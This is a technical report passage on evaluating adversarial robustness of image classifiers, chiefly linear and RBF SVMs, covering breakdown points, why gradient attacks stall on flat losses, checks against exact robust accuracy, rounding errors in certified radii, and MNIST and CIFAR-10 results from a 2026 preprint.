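Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove that for any two disjoint sets of budgets, one can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier has the lower robust error throughout the first set and the other has the lower robust error throughout the second. They also found published neural networks whose ranking changes with the budget. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had an error of 38% under a maximum-norm budget of 1/255, against 43% for a network trained with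 a provably robust loss. At 8/255, the errors were 92% and 73%, respectively. These errors come from PGD attacks, so they are lower bounds on the robust error. Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported only one budget.

For a single two-class linear classifier with no box constraint on the inputs, the choice of norm doesn't change the shape of the curve. Each point's distance is its signed score divided by a constant that depends on the norm, so changing the norm only stretches or compresses the budget axis, as Göpfert and colleagues prove. In the five-point example, ‖w‖₂ = 0.56, and the Euclidean thresholds range from 0.36 to 4.64, 28 times the maximum-norm thresholds.

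The ranking of two linear classifiers can depend on the norm, because changing the norm rescales each classifier's distances by its own factor. Suppose one SVM uses a single pixel and its test examples lie at maximum-norm distances between 0.1 and 0.3 from its boundary, while another spreads equal weights over 784 pixels and all its examples lie at 0.2. Their accuracy curves cross at 0.2. Under a Euclidean budget, the first SVM's distances stay between 0.1 and 0.3, but the second's become 5.6, so the curves no longer cross.

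### Many small changes and random noise

A budget of 0.07 changes each pixel by 7% of its range, yet it cancels a signed score of 1.1. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this by adding up the contributions of all the features. If the average absolute weight is m and there are n features, the score moves by εmn, so the effect grows with n even though no feature changes by more than ε. They compare this to "accidental steganography", because the classifier responds to a hidden message rather than to much stronger signals in the image.

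The product mn equals ‖w‖₁. For a fixed ‖w‖₂, it is smallest when only one weight is nonzero, where it equals ‖w‖₂, and largest when all d weights have the same absolute value, where it equals √d ‖w‖₂. The five-point example reaches this upper limit, with ‖w‖₁ = 28 × 0.56 = 15.68.

High dimension alone is not enough to make a classifier fragile, because the clean score may grow with the number of features as well. If b = 0, the maximum-norm distance can be written as

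y g(x)/‖w‖₁ = Σ |w_f| (y sign(w_f) x_f) / Σ |w_f|,

which is a weighted average over the features, not a sum. Each term is positive if the feature's value supports the correct class and negative if it opposes it. An average of 0.07 over 784 pixels means that the evidence is thin everywhere but points the right way on balance. That can be enough for high clean accuracy, and it is also all that an attacker has to remove from each pixel.

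Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. If every pixel moves by ε up or down at random, the changes in score mostly cancel, and their sum has mean zero and standard deviation ε‖w‖₂. At ε = 0.1, that standard deviation is 0.056 in the example, compared with a worst-case shift of 1.568. The weakest of the five points, with a signed score of 0.2, is misclassified under an attack with a budget of 0.013, but random changes of 0.1 would cause this only once in several thousand draws. The standard deviation would match that point's score only at an ε of about 0.36.

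Several papers prove theorems about this gap. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) finds that a linear classifier's robustness to worst-case perturbations and its robustness to uniform random noise differ by a factor of about √d. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the analysis to curved boundaries by taking their curvature into account. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (2018) obtains the factor √d for other kinds of noise, provided that the weight vector is random. Some such condition is necessary under a maximum-norm budget. If an SVM uses only one pixel, random changes of ±ε cannot average out across pixels, and whenever the change to that pixel has the harmful sign, it does as much damage as an attack.

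Noise tests are therefore a poor substitute for an attack. Training on noise is also a poor substitute for training on attacks, at least in the one experiment that Goodfellow and colleagues report, with a maxout network (a type of neural network) on MNIST. The network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples with no defence, 86.2% after training with random changes of ±ε, 90.4% after training with uniform noise, and 17.9% after training on FGSM examples.

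### The threes and sevens of 2014

In the best-known demonstration of the shift, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM at ε = 0.25 on MNIST threes and sevens, which raised the error rate of logistic regression from 1.6% to 99%. Softmax regression, a ten-class linear model, had an error rate of 99.9% at the same budget, with an average confidence of 79.3%.

These results showed that a simple linear model is vulnerable too, at a time when many researchers blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks for adversarial examples. They reveal little about the shape of the accuracy curve, only that the breakdown point lies between 0 and 0.25. If Goodfellow and colleagues applied their formula as printed, without clipping pixel values to the valid range, valid images might have produced fewer errors.

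A change of 0.25 per pixel is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the budget by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate changes within a range of width 0.5, and that people can still read the altered digits. They add that the perturbation has no recognisable connection with threes and sevens. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) rejects this claim. The weight vector points roughly from the average image of one class to the average image of the other, as it would in a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class average. On this reading, the attack adds some of a seven to a three, and the paper questions whether the results are adversarial examples at all. It makes the same observation about linear SVMs on MNIST. This objection affects how the errors are interpreted but does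 not change the error rate.

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* reran the test on a model trained differently. Its weights started as the average three minus the average seven, and training then adjusted them under a penalty on their size. Its error was higher on clean inputs (4% instead of 1.6%) but lower at ε = 0.25 (59% instead of 99%). The perturbation therefore cut accuracy from 96% to 41%, which is slightly less than half, so the breakdown point was below 0.25 but probably not by much. The paper considers even the 59% uninformative on its own and recommends reporting how steeply accuracy falls as the budget grows.

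The formula that Goodfellow and colleagues give for training on attacked examples contains an error. It multiplies the shift ε‖w‖₁ by the label, which would make the attack increase the margin of examples with label −1. The loss should depend on y g(x) − ε‖w‖₁ for both classes, because the attack lowers every example's margin by the same amount and so shifts the whole histogram left.

### The smallest margin and the typical one

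If the training data are linearly separable, a hard-margin SVM, which allows no shortfalls, maximises the distance from the decision boundary to the closest training examples. The breakdown point depends on the median distance instead, so a wide margin does not guarantee a late breakdown point.

For example, suppose the positive class has nine training points at (2, 0) and one at (0.4, 1.2), and the negative class has the same points with both features negated. The hard-margin SVM has weights in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and all twenty points lie at a Euclidean distance of 1.2 from its decision boundary. For a classifier that uses only the first feature, eighteen points lie at a distance of 2 and the other two at 0.4.

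| Classifier | Smallest distance | Average distance | Median distance | Accuracy at budget 1 | Accuracy at budget 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-margin SVM | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 100% | 0% |
| First feature only | 0.4 | 1.84 | 2 | 90% | 90% |

Both classifiers label every training point correctly, but accommodating one unusual point in each class turns the SVM's boundary toward the other nine.

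Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, observed this tension on real images. They trained logistic regression by gradient descent to separate MNIST zeros from ones. Because these classes are linearly separable, a theorem of Soudry and colleagues implies that the direction of the weights converges to that of the hard-margin SVM. During training, the smallest Euclidean distance from an example to the boundary kept rising toward the SVM's value, but the average distance dropped sharply after the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and kept falling even after the training error reached zero. The histogram of distances shifted left until it resembled the SVM's, and the smallest perturbations that reached the boundary became harder to see.

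Overfitting in the usual sense doesn't explain this, since the test error did not rise and the average distance fell on the test set as well. In a shorter workshop paper, Wu and Yu conclude that, among classifiers without training errors, standard training favours the one whose smallest distance is largest, at the expense of the average distance. They note that it is easy to construct symmetrical data on which the two don't conflict. The evidence is also limited to Euclidean distances, and gives the average, whereas the breakdown point requires the median. But if the whole histogram of distances moves left, the median falls too.

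The average has a ceiling that helps to explain the result. With equally many examples in each class, the offset cancels, and the average signed Euclidean distance is

½ w·(μ₊ − μ₋)/‖w‖₂,

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average images of the two classes. This is at most half the distance between the averages, and w reaches that limit only if it points straight from one average to the other. The model in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* started from exactly such weights. The further an SVM turns away from that direction to suit its closest examples, the more average distance it gives up.

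Wu and Yu also tried to raise the average distance directly, with a term that rewards distance for correctly classified examples up to a cap, so that a few remote examples don't dominate. The term doubled or tripled the average distance of their ten-class logistic regression models and of networks with one hidden layer. For the MNIST network, clean accuracy fell from 98.24% to 96.01%, while accuracy under a Euclidean PGD attack with a budget of 1.0 rose from 49.23% to 81.01%. The training also constrained the network's weight matrices, and the constraint alone gave 80.62%, so the reward for distance contributed little at this budget. It contributed more at a budget of 2.0, where accuracy was 38.44% with the reward and 34.07% with the constraint alone.

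### Margin-drop coordinates for a linear score

For a classifier with curved boundaries, the shift is no longer the same for every example or exactly proportional to ε. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, separate the sources of the difference. They start from the clean margin, the true class's score minus that of the highest-scoring rival, and from the drop in this margin that the gradient at the clean image predicts. Under a maximum-norm budget the predicted drop is ε times the 1-norm of the gradient. They then define three quantities for each correctly classified image:

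- margin slack, λ = clean margin / predicted drop
- one-step shortfall, κ = (predicted drop − actual FGSM drop) / predicted drop
- drift, ρ = (PGD drop − actual FGSM drop) / predicted drop

The margin that remains after the attack, in units of the predicted drop, is

m = λ + κ − 1 − ρ,

and the image survives if m is positive. PGD counts FGSM's perturbation among its candidates, so ρ is never negative.

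For a linear score without a box constraint, FGSM achieves the predicted drop exactly and PGD cannot improve on it, so κ and ρ are both zero. This leaves m = λ − 1, where λ is the example's distance to the boundary divided by ε. At ε = 0.1, the five test points have λ = 0.13, 0.38, 0.70, 1.15 and 1.66, and the two with λ > 1 are still classified correctly under attack, as in the table.

Clipping to the pixel range can make κ positive even for a linear SVM. In the four-feature example with a black third pixel, the predicted drop at ε = 0.28 is 0.308 and the actual drop is 0.252. This gives λ = 0.97, κ = 0.18 and m = 0.16, so the SVM still classifies the input correctly although λ is below 1. Drift remains zero because clipped FGSM is still the strongest maximum-norm attack. A positive ρ on a two-class linear SVM therefore indicates a mistake in the one-step attack or in the recorded scores.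 This inference fails under a Euclidean budget, because a stronger attack than the clipped one-step perturbation may exist.

With ten classes, m compares the correct class only with the incorrect class that scored highest on the clean image. A perturbation may reach another class more easily, so a positive m does not guarantee a correct answer.

Huang and colleagues developed the coordinates for 42 pretrained image encoders, each with a linear classifier on top. The classifier is linear in the encoder's features but not in the pixels, so κ and ρ are not zero. Their paper uses "budget" to mean the number of attack steps and restarts, while the allowed perturbation stays fixed, at a Euclidean length of 0.25 in the main experiment. The encoder ViT-B/16 still classified 60.1% of its originally correct images correctly after 10 steps of PGD, but only 8.4% after 200. Across all 42 encoders, the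 rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006 for accuracy after 10 steps and 0.811 for median drift. A two-class linear SVM under a maximum-norm attack should lose no more accuracy once PGD has taken enough steps to cross the allowed range.

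## When a gradient attack stalls and how to detect it

Many testers run a ready-made FGSM or PGD attack instead of calculating robustness exactly, and count the examples that survive. If they use the gradient of the hinge loss because the SVM was trained on it, the attack can leave most of the test set unchanged, and the testers then count those examples as robust.

### The flat part of the hinge loss

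The test point with a signed score of 1.1 in the five-point example has a hinge loss of max(0, 1 − 1.1) = 0. A tiny change to any pixel leaves the signed score above 1 and the loss at 0, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is zero for all 784 pixels. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image at any budget. PGD computes the same zero gradient at every step and never leaves its starting point. The SVM classifies the unchanged image correctly, so the test counts it as surviving the attack, although a change of 0.070 per pixel would bring it to the decision boundary.

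The points with signed scores of 0.2 and 0.6 have a positive loss, so FGSM finds the strongest perturbation for them. The attack lowers their scores further below 1, so they stay out of the flat region. It fails on the other three points because they start in that region.

| Budget ε | True robust accuracy | Accuracy under an attack on the hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 80% | 80% |
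| 0.05 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.10 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.15 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 60% |
| 1 | 0% | 60% |

The two columns agree until the budget reaches 0.070, so a tester who tries only small budgets sees nothing wrong. At larger budgets, the accuracy measured under the attack stays at 60%, even when every pixel may take any value. Because measured accuracy never falls to half of its clean level, the SVM appears to have no breakdown point.

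The plateau's height equals the share of test examples whose clean signed score exceeds 1. Training pushes signed scores up to 1 or more, so an accurate SVM may well have most of its test set in the flat region of the hinge loss. The squared hinge loss produces the same plateau.

### Random starts and the scale of the weights

PGD often starts from a random point within the budget, which might move an example out of the flat region. If each pixel changes by a random amount between −ε and ε, the change in score has a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂/√3. At ε = 0.2, that is 0.2 × 0.56/1.73, or about 0.065.

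The margin of the point at 1.1 has to fall by 0.1, about one and a half standard deviations, before its loss becomes positive. Roughly 6% of random starts achieve this, so the chance that at least one of 20 restarts succeeds is about 72%. The margin of the point at 1.8 has to fall by 0.8, more than twelve standard deviations, so no practical number of restarts will make its loss positive. Random starts therefore lower the reported accuracy from 60% to 40% at best, while the true figure is 0%.

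Rescaling w and b has a much larger effect because it moves signed scores into or out of the flat region, even though it doesn't change any decision or any point's distance to the boundary.

| Factor applied to w and b | Signed scores | Reported accuracy at ε = 0.2 | True accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.26 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 to 1.30 | 20% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.20 to 2.60 | 60% | 0% |
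| 10 | 2.0 to 26 | 100% | 0% |

A stalled attack can make a comparison of training settings misleading. A larger regularisation constant C tends to produce larger scores, so a model trained with a large C may appear robust to an attack on the hinge loss only because of the scale of its scores.

### Losses that round to zero

In theory, the cross-entropy loss, which most attack software uses by default, has no flat region. For two classes and a signed score s, the loss is log(1 + e^(−s)) and its gradient is −y w/(1 + e^s). The factor 1/(1 + e^s) shrinks as s grows but never reaches zero. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so the attack is optimal in exact arithmetic.

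However, software may calculate the fraction as 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the true class. Rounding makes p exactly 1 once s exceeds about 17 in single precision or about 37 in double precision. The gradient is then exactly zero, and the example stalls just as it does with the hinge loss.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 100 steps of PGD against a published CIFAR-10 network, using 1,000 test images and a maximum-norm budget of 0.031. On the unmodified network, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the class scores by a constant of up to 1,000, which changes none of the network's decisions, restored the gradient and gave a far more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

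That network came from a paper proposing a robust model, but the problem also arises in ordinary training. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six classifiers, including a linear SVM, to decide whether a voter has marked a bubble on a ballot. Standard gradient attacks on the three convolutional networks failed on some images even with an unlimited budget, because numerical instability caused the computed gradients to be zero. According to their paper, all earlier examples of the problem involved defences against adversarial examples.

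One remedy is to scale the scores before computing the loss. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) derives a scaling factor that minimises the relative rounding error in the cross-entropy gradient. For a linear SVM, it is simpler to leave out the loss and follow the gradient of the score.

### Several rivals in one loss

With ten classes, an attack can fail even when its gradient is large and accurate. A common loss is the highest rival score minus the true class's score. The highest-scoring rival may change as the attack alters the image, and the attack then switches its target to the new rival.

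In a one-feature version of the earlier example, the true class has a score of 1.0, rival A has 0.8 and rival B has 0.5. Changing the feature by δ makes the true class's lead 0.2 − 0.5δ over A and 0.5 + 2.5δ over B. With a budget of 0.3, no allowed change makes A win, but any δ below −0.2 makes B win. PGD starts at δ = 0, where A is the closer rival, and increases δ to reduce A's deficit. It stalls at δ = 0.3, where the true class still leads A by 0.05. A random start succeeds only if it falls below −0.1, where B is the closer rival, which happens one time in three.

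Cross-entropy instead combines the directions toward all the rival classes, weighting each by its probability. In this example the combined direction happens to point toward B, so the attack works. Multiplying all the scores by ten increases A's weight relative to B's so much that the attack moves toward A and fails. The scale of the scores has again changed the test's outcome without changing the classifier's predictions.

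Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, ran this kind of experiment a million times on random linear classifiers with three classes and one input feature. PGD with two restarts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that could be pushed into a wrong class, and on 92.39% of those for which only one of the two wrong classes was reachable. Attacking each wrong class in turn succeeded every time, and the paper proves that this is optimal for any linear model if the set of allowed perturbations is convex, as it is for every budget and box considered here. The gap widened as the number of classes grew and the number of reachable wrong classes shrank. PGD on a combined loss is therefore least reliable for the classifiers that look most robust, since a fairly robust classifier has few reachable wrong classes.

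The same ordering appears in neural networks, where no proof applies. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) ran 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 with each kind of loss. The attack succeeded on 48.27% of images with cross-entropy, 49.13% when the loss used the rival class that currently scored highest, and 51.36% when it used each rival class in turn.

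Croce and Hein proposed a loss that is immune to rescaling, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly classified image it is

−(true score − second-highest score) / (true score − third-highest score).

Multiplying all scores by a constant does not change the DLR loss. On a linear SVM, though, its denominator brings a third class into the gradient, so the first step may not be the best one toward any single rival class. Gao and colleagues compared seven ways of rescaling the scores for attacks aimed at a chosen rival and found that leaving the scores unscaled worked best. With two classes there is no third score, so Mahmood and colleagues had to modify the DLR loss before using it on ballots.

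### Steps, clipping and preprocessing

PGD also falls short if its steps add up to less than the perturbation budget. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) catalogues the ways gradient attacks fail and re-examines published defences, using 100 test images for each. One defence, an ensemble of networks, kept 48% accuracy against 10 steps of PGD, the number its inventors had used, but 0% against 100 steps.

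Attacks that use the gradient itself instead of its sign can be extremely slow. In the five-point example, each entry of the score's gradient is 0.02 in size, so a step of 0.01 times the gradient moves a pixel by 0.0002. The attack then needs 1,000 steps to use up a budget of 0.2. In Pintor and colleagues' tests, a detector-based defence kept 77% accuracy under 50 such steps. After they normalised the gradient and doubled the number of steps, its accuracy was 1%.

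An attack that has stopped moving has not necessarily failed. Under a maximum-norm budget, PGD on the score of a linear SVM ends at a corner of the allowed region, with every useful pixel changed by ε or at the end of its range. Each further step leaves the region and the projection puts the image back. The perturbation no longer changes and neither does the score, which looks like a stall but is the best possible result. To tell the cases apart, compare the fall in the signed score with D(ε), the largest fall that the budget and the box allow. Here are four runs on the test point with a signed score of 1.8, ignoring the box:

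| Attack | Budget ε | Final signed score | Fall as a share of D(ε) | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the hinge loss | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0 | stalled at the start |
| PGD on the score, 10 steps of 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.232 | 0.5 | too few or too small steps |
| PGD on the score, 10 steps of 0.05 | 0.2 | −1.336 | 1 | optimal, example misclassified |
| PGD on the score, 10 steps of 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.232 | 1 | optimal, example robust |

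The second and fourth runs return the same image with the same score. This result proves that the example is robust at a budget of 0.1, but not at 0.2, because the attack stopped halfway to the larger limit.

Clipping can interfere with a gradient attack. Cutting off a Euclidean step at the pixel range wastes part of the budget, as the exact solution showed. A more basic mistake is to clip standardised features to the range 0 to 1, which overwrites every negative value and so tests a different image. Clipping inside the classifier can also make a gradient zero. If a random start pushes a black pixel below zero and the classifier treats it as zero, small changes to that pixel have no effect, so the attack leaves it unchanged even when it should brighten it. Clipping the random start to the valid range first avoids this.

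Preprocessing that changes pixel values in jumps can stall a gradient attack on every pixel. For example, if an SVM receives each pixel as 0 or 1, depending on whether its brightness is below 0.5, a tiny change to the image almost never alters the SVM's input, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. A standard remedy is to treat the preprocessing step as having derivative 1 when calculating the gradient. For a linear SVM with a maximum-norm budget, this still finds the strongest attack, which moves each pixel as far as possible in the harmful direction, as long as the preprocessing treats each pixel separately and never lowers a pixel's output when its brightness increases.

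Thresholding may also make the classifier truly more robust. At a budget of 0.2, an attacker can flip only pixels with a brightness between 0.3 and 0.7, and most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1. We need the exact calculation to tell how much of a high accuracy is genuine, because a zero gradient alone doesn't show this.

JPEG compression mixes neighbouring pixels, so this argument doesn't cover it, but the remedy still works well in practice. Pintor and colleagues tested a network behind JPEG compression and another layer designed to frustrate gradients. Attacks computed without these two components and transferred to the full system left it 74% accurate. When the attack approximated their gradients and aimed for confident errors, accuracy fell to about 1%.

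### Kernel SVMs, where the score itself can be flat

Following the score solves the hinge-loss problem for a linear SVM, whose score has a constant gradient. SVMs with curved boundaries offer no such guarantee. The most common kind uses the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, and its score is

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖₂²) + b,

where the xᵢ are the support vectors. Each support vector contributes a bump to the score, and a larger γ makes the bumps narrower. At a Euclidean distance of 5 from a support vector, the exponential is 0.78 for γ = 0.01 but only 0.000004 for γ = 0.5. Far from all support vectors the score is practically equal to b, and its gradient is close to zero.

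Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, studied how this affects gradient attacks. They tracked the score for up to 30 steps, because they judged that more would make the changes obvious to a human, and counted the test images that ended up misclassified. They also scaled each step so that its largest pixel change was at least a few grey levels. Tiny gradients therefore didn't slow the attack, but they could still move it in the wrong direction. In a two-feature illustration, some points moved away from the boundary, because becoming less like one class doesn't necessarily make a point more like the other.

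For SVMs that separate ones from twos on MNIST, the success rate of attacks on ones collapsed within a narrow range of γ, while clean accuracy hardly changed:

| SVM | Clean accuracy | Ones turned into twos |
|---|---|---|
| RBF, γ = 0.05 | 99.5% | 100% |
| RBF, γ = 0.1 | 99.8% | 90.1% |
| RBF, γ = 0.11 | 99.7% | 68.9% |
| RBF, γ = 0.125 | 99.5% | 36.3% |
| RBF, γ = 0.5 | 98.6% | 1.5% |
| Linear, C = 1000 | 99.3% | 100% |

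Against linear SVMs, the attack succeeded on every image for all three pairs of digits, in both directions and at both values of C, and again with all ten digits. This confirms that an attack on the score of a linear SVM doesn't get stuck. The results don't give a robust accuracy at a small budget, because the attack could run for up to 30 steps. The average total change for the digit pairs was between 18.4 and 39.5, or 0.02 to 0.05 per pixel.

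Han and Rubinstein suggest choosing γ to defend against gradient attacks. They predict how well this will work by measuring the distance from each support vector to the nearest support vector of the other class. The attack succeeds less often when fewer of these distances are within 2/√γ.

The second experiment shows why such a defence is fragile. With ten digits and γ = 0.5, an attack that followed the score of the predicted class succeeded on only about 24% of images. Following the ratio of the highest score to the second-highest forces the attack to raise a rival class's score relative to the top one. This increased success to 100% on all five SVMs, with an average total change of about 18, no larger than in the earlier successful cases. Adversarial examples had therefore existed within reach of the first attack, and its low success rate was due to the attack rather than the classifier.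 On a second digit collection, USPS, the ratio raised success from 38.2% to only 71.2%, because the second-highest score there was always negative. The ratio is also useless with two classes, where one score is the negative of the other, so the steep drop in the table has not been checked this way.

Flat RBF scores can also weaken attacks that use the DLR loss. Pintor and colleagues attacked a defence that uses RBF SVMs to reject unusual inputs. The defence's scores tended to be nearly equal far from the training data, which made the denominator of the DLR loss extremely small. The defence kept 20% accuracy under an attack with this loss, compared with 2% under the same attack with cross-entropy.

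A well-tuned attack often succeeds against an RBF SVM. SecML's *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning models*, a tutorial for a Python library, trains one on artificial data with two features scaled to between 0 and 1. Although cross-validation selected γ = 100, perturbations with a Euclidean norm as small as 0.1 could evade the classifier. PGD needed 39 gradient evaluations for one example, and a version with a line search needed 6. The tutorial recommends tuning the solver settings for each problem.

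### Checking an attack on a linear SVM

The attack should follow the score from the start. With two classes it maximises −y g(x), and with ten it maximises gₖ(x) − g_y(x) for each rival k separately. If the software requires a hinge loss, replacing the 1 in max(0, 1 − y g(x)) with a number larger than every signed score in the test set has the same effect. Software that accepts only probabilities may already have discarded the information in the scores. Pintor and colleagues describe defensive distillation, a defence that kept 95% accuracy when the attack used the probabilities but 1% when it used the scores behind them.

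It helps to count the test images whose gradient is exactly zero before running the attack. Pintor and colleagues check ten random images, because one failure is enough to signal a problem. A linear SVM takes so little compute to evaluate that one can check the whole test set, and the count also gives the height of the false plateau.

The next step is to compute the exact robust accuracy with the same budget, pixel range and preprocessing as the attack. Under a maximum-norm budget, it should equal the accuracy under attack at every ε. If the accuracy under attack is higher, the attack has missed perturbations that exist. If it is lower, some of the attack's images probably exceed the budget or the pixel range. Comparing thresholds example by example is better than comparing percentages, since errors in both directions can cancel in an average.

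Agreement between FGSM and PGD cannot replace this comparison, because the two also agree when the hinge loss is flat and neither attack moves the input. Checking whether the loss has levelled off has the same weakness, because the loss in a stalled attack is level from the first step.

Readers of a published test usually have no access to the weights, but they can check the reported accuracy at large budgets. At ε = 1 every pixel may take any value between 0 and 1, so an attacker can turn any image into any other. As long as the SVM assigns at least one valid image to each class, its true accuracy at ε = 1 is zero. If the reported accuracy levels off above zero, the attack has failed. Pintor and colleagues ran an attack with an unlimited budget on ten images for each of six published robust image classifiers. It failed on at least two images for each classifier, and they concluded that the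 reported robustness of all six might be unreliable. Reaching zero at ε = 1 is weaker evidence that an attack works, because an attack with too few steps at small budgets may still reach zero at large ones.

An attack that doesn't use gradients gives an independent check. If it finds errors that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack has failed. For a linear SVM that classifies 784-pixel images and returns its scores, 785 queries are enough: one for the original image and one with each pixel slightly changed. The differences in score give all the weights, which are enough to compute the exact attack. The queries have to return the score rather than the hinge loss, because a search guided by the loss would stall in the same flat region as the gradient attack.

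For other classifiers, Croce and Hein combined three gradient-based attacks with the gradient-free Square Attack in a package called AutoAttack. They tested it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and for all but two it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. Its targeted DLR loss uses the four highest class scores, so it doesn't apply to a two-class SVM. Pintor and colleagues warn that gradient-free attacks can also miss errors, since finding adversarial examples is harder without gradients. They add that errors can also get past their own checks, which detect only known failures. A linear SVM is one of the few classifiers for which the exact calculation shows whether an attack has failed.

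### Rounding errors in the exact answer

Rounding errors can make an example appear safe when it isn't, even if its certified radius is computed from an exact formula. A certified radius is a distance within which no perturbation can change the prediction. For a two-class linear SVM with a Euclidean budget, it is |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂. A computer rounds at each step of this formula, so the result may be slightly too large.

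Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found adversarial examples in the resulting gap. Their attack moves the image straight toward the boundary by the computed radius, then tries thousands of nearly identical perturbations, each made by nudging the entries to neighbouring floating-point numbers. An attempt succeeds if the prediction changes and the perturbation's length stays within the computed radius.

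The experiments used 45 linear SVMs, one for each pair of MNIST digits, trained on pixel values from 0 to 255. In the weaker of two threat models, the perturbation's length is computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so it may be underestimated. Under this model, the attack succeeded at least once against 44 of the 45 SVMs, with the highest success rate, 23.24% of test images, on the SVM separating ones from fives. The stronger model required a guaranteed upper bound on the true length to fit within the certified radius. Success rates then fell to at most 0.16%, and 34 SVMs had no violations. A correct certificate would allow no violations under either model.

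These violations are tiny. In one example, the computed radius was 333.6087764918925 (about 1.31 on the 0 to 1 scale) and the perturbation measured 333.6087764918924, a difference in the thirteenth decimal place. An error of that size won't visibly change an accuracy curve, but it makes a claim of guaranteed safety false.

Subtracting a small constant from the radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the rounding error grows with the size of the values and the number of features. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with extreme values for which the error reached about 1,000. They recommend interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper bound for every operation, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. Using the lower bound as the certified radius reduced the attack's success rate on randomly generated linear classifiers to zero in both threat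 models.

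## What has been measured on MNIST and CIFAR-10

*Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models*, a July 2026 preprint, attacked linear SVMs on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at several perturbation budgets. It trained the SVMs with the squared hinge loss and C = 5, and also tested logistic regression and a random forest of 100 decision trees. It trained each model on at most 15,000 images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and ran the experiments with three random seeds. The FGSM and PGD attacks came from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library. The preprint doesn't specify the norm, but the maximum norm is the library's default and the usual choice for FGSM.

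The table gives the average accuracy of the two linear models over the three seeds.

| Data | Budget | SVM, FGSM | SVM, PGD | Logistic regression, FGSM | Logistic regression, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 90.54% | 90.54% | 91.34% | 91.34% |
| | 0.01 | 75.83% | 78.03% | 85.56% | 85.51% |
| | 0.02 | 54.28% | 55.60% | 77.66% | 77.32% |
| | 0.05 | 10.65% | 14.26% | 34.82% | 31.92% |
| | 0.10 | 0.51% | 0.84% | 2.62% | 1.94% |
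| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 32.46% | 32.46% | 35.62% | 35.62% |
| | 0.001 | 7.34% | 7.69% | 23.97% | 23.88% |
| | 0.002 | 1.22% | 1.26% | 15.54% | 15.28% |
| | 0.005 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 3.38% | 3.04% |
| | 0.01 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.22% | 0.16% |

The breakdown point is the perturbation budget at which the SVM's accuracy falls to half its clean level. On MNIST, it lies between 0.02 and 0.05, and linear interpolation between the measurements at those budgets puts it near 0.026, or about 7 grey levels out of 255. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is already below half its clean level at the smallest budget tested. Linear interpolation between the clean accuracy and that measurement puts the breakdown point at roughly 0.0006, or about a sixth of a grey level.

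An ordinary image file with 256 levels per colour can't store such a perturbation, because rounding to the nearest level would erase any change below 0.00196, including the whole attack at a budget of 0.001. The SVM is still vulnerable to changes that a file can store. The smallest of these is one grey level, or 0.0039, and a budget of that size includes every perturbation allowed at 0.002, where accuracy was down to 1.22%.

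Logistic regression had higher accuracy under attack at every budget, with estimated breakdown points near 0.041 on MNIST and 0.0017 on CIFAR-10. This would show that logistic regression is more robust only if the attacks on it came close to the worst case.

Decision trees provide no gradient, so the preprint did not attack the random forest directly, but applied perturbations computed on a separately trained logistic regression model. Under FGSM, the forest's accuracy fell from 94.29% to 28.75% on MNIST at 0.1, but only from 41.06% to 40.31% on CIFAR-10 at 0.01. The preprint acknowledges that an attack designed for the trees might reduce accuracy much more.

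### What the preprint means by stalling and collapse

The SVM's accuracy does not level off above zero, so these results do not show the severe failure described earlier, in which an attack on the hinge loss leaves a large part of the test set unchanged. PGD is still weaker than FGSM against the SVM at all four MNIST budgets and at the first two CIFAR-10 budgets. Against logistic regression, PGD is always slightly stronger.

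The preprint calls the SVM result "gradient stalling". It suggests that PGD's small steps carry an image across the decision boundary early, after which the gradient of the squared hinge loss may vanish or oscillate. FGSM supposedly avoids this by using the whole budget in one step. The preprint also uses "margin collapse" without defining it, as another name for gradient stalling in one table and as a separate weakness of hinge-loss models in the deployment advice. As this report uses the term, margin collapse lowers measured accuracy, whereas a stalled attack leaves it too high.

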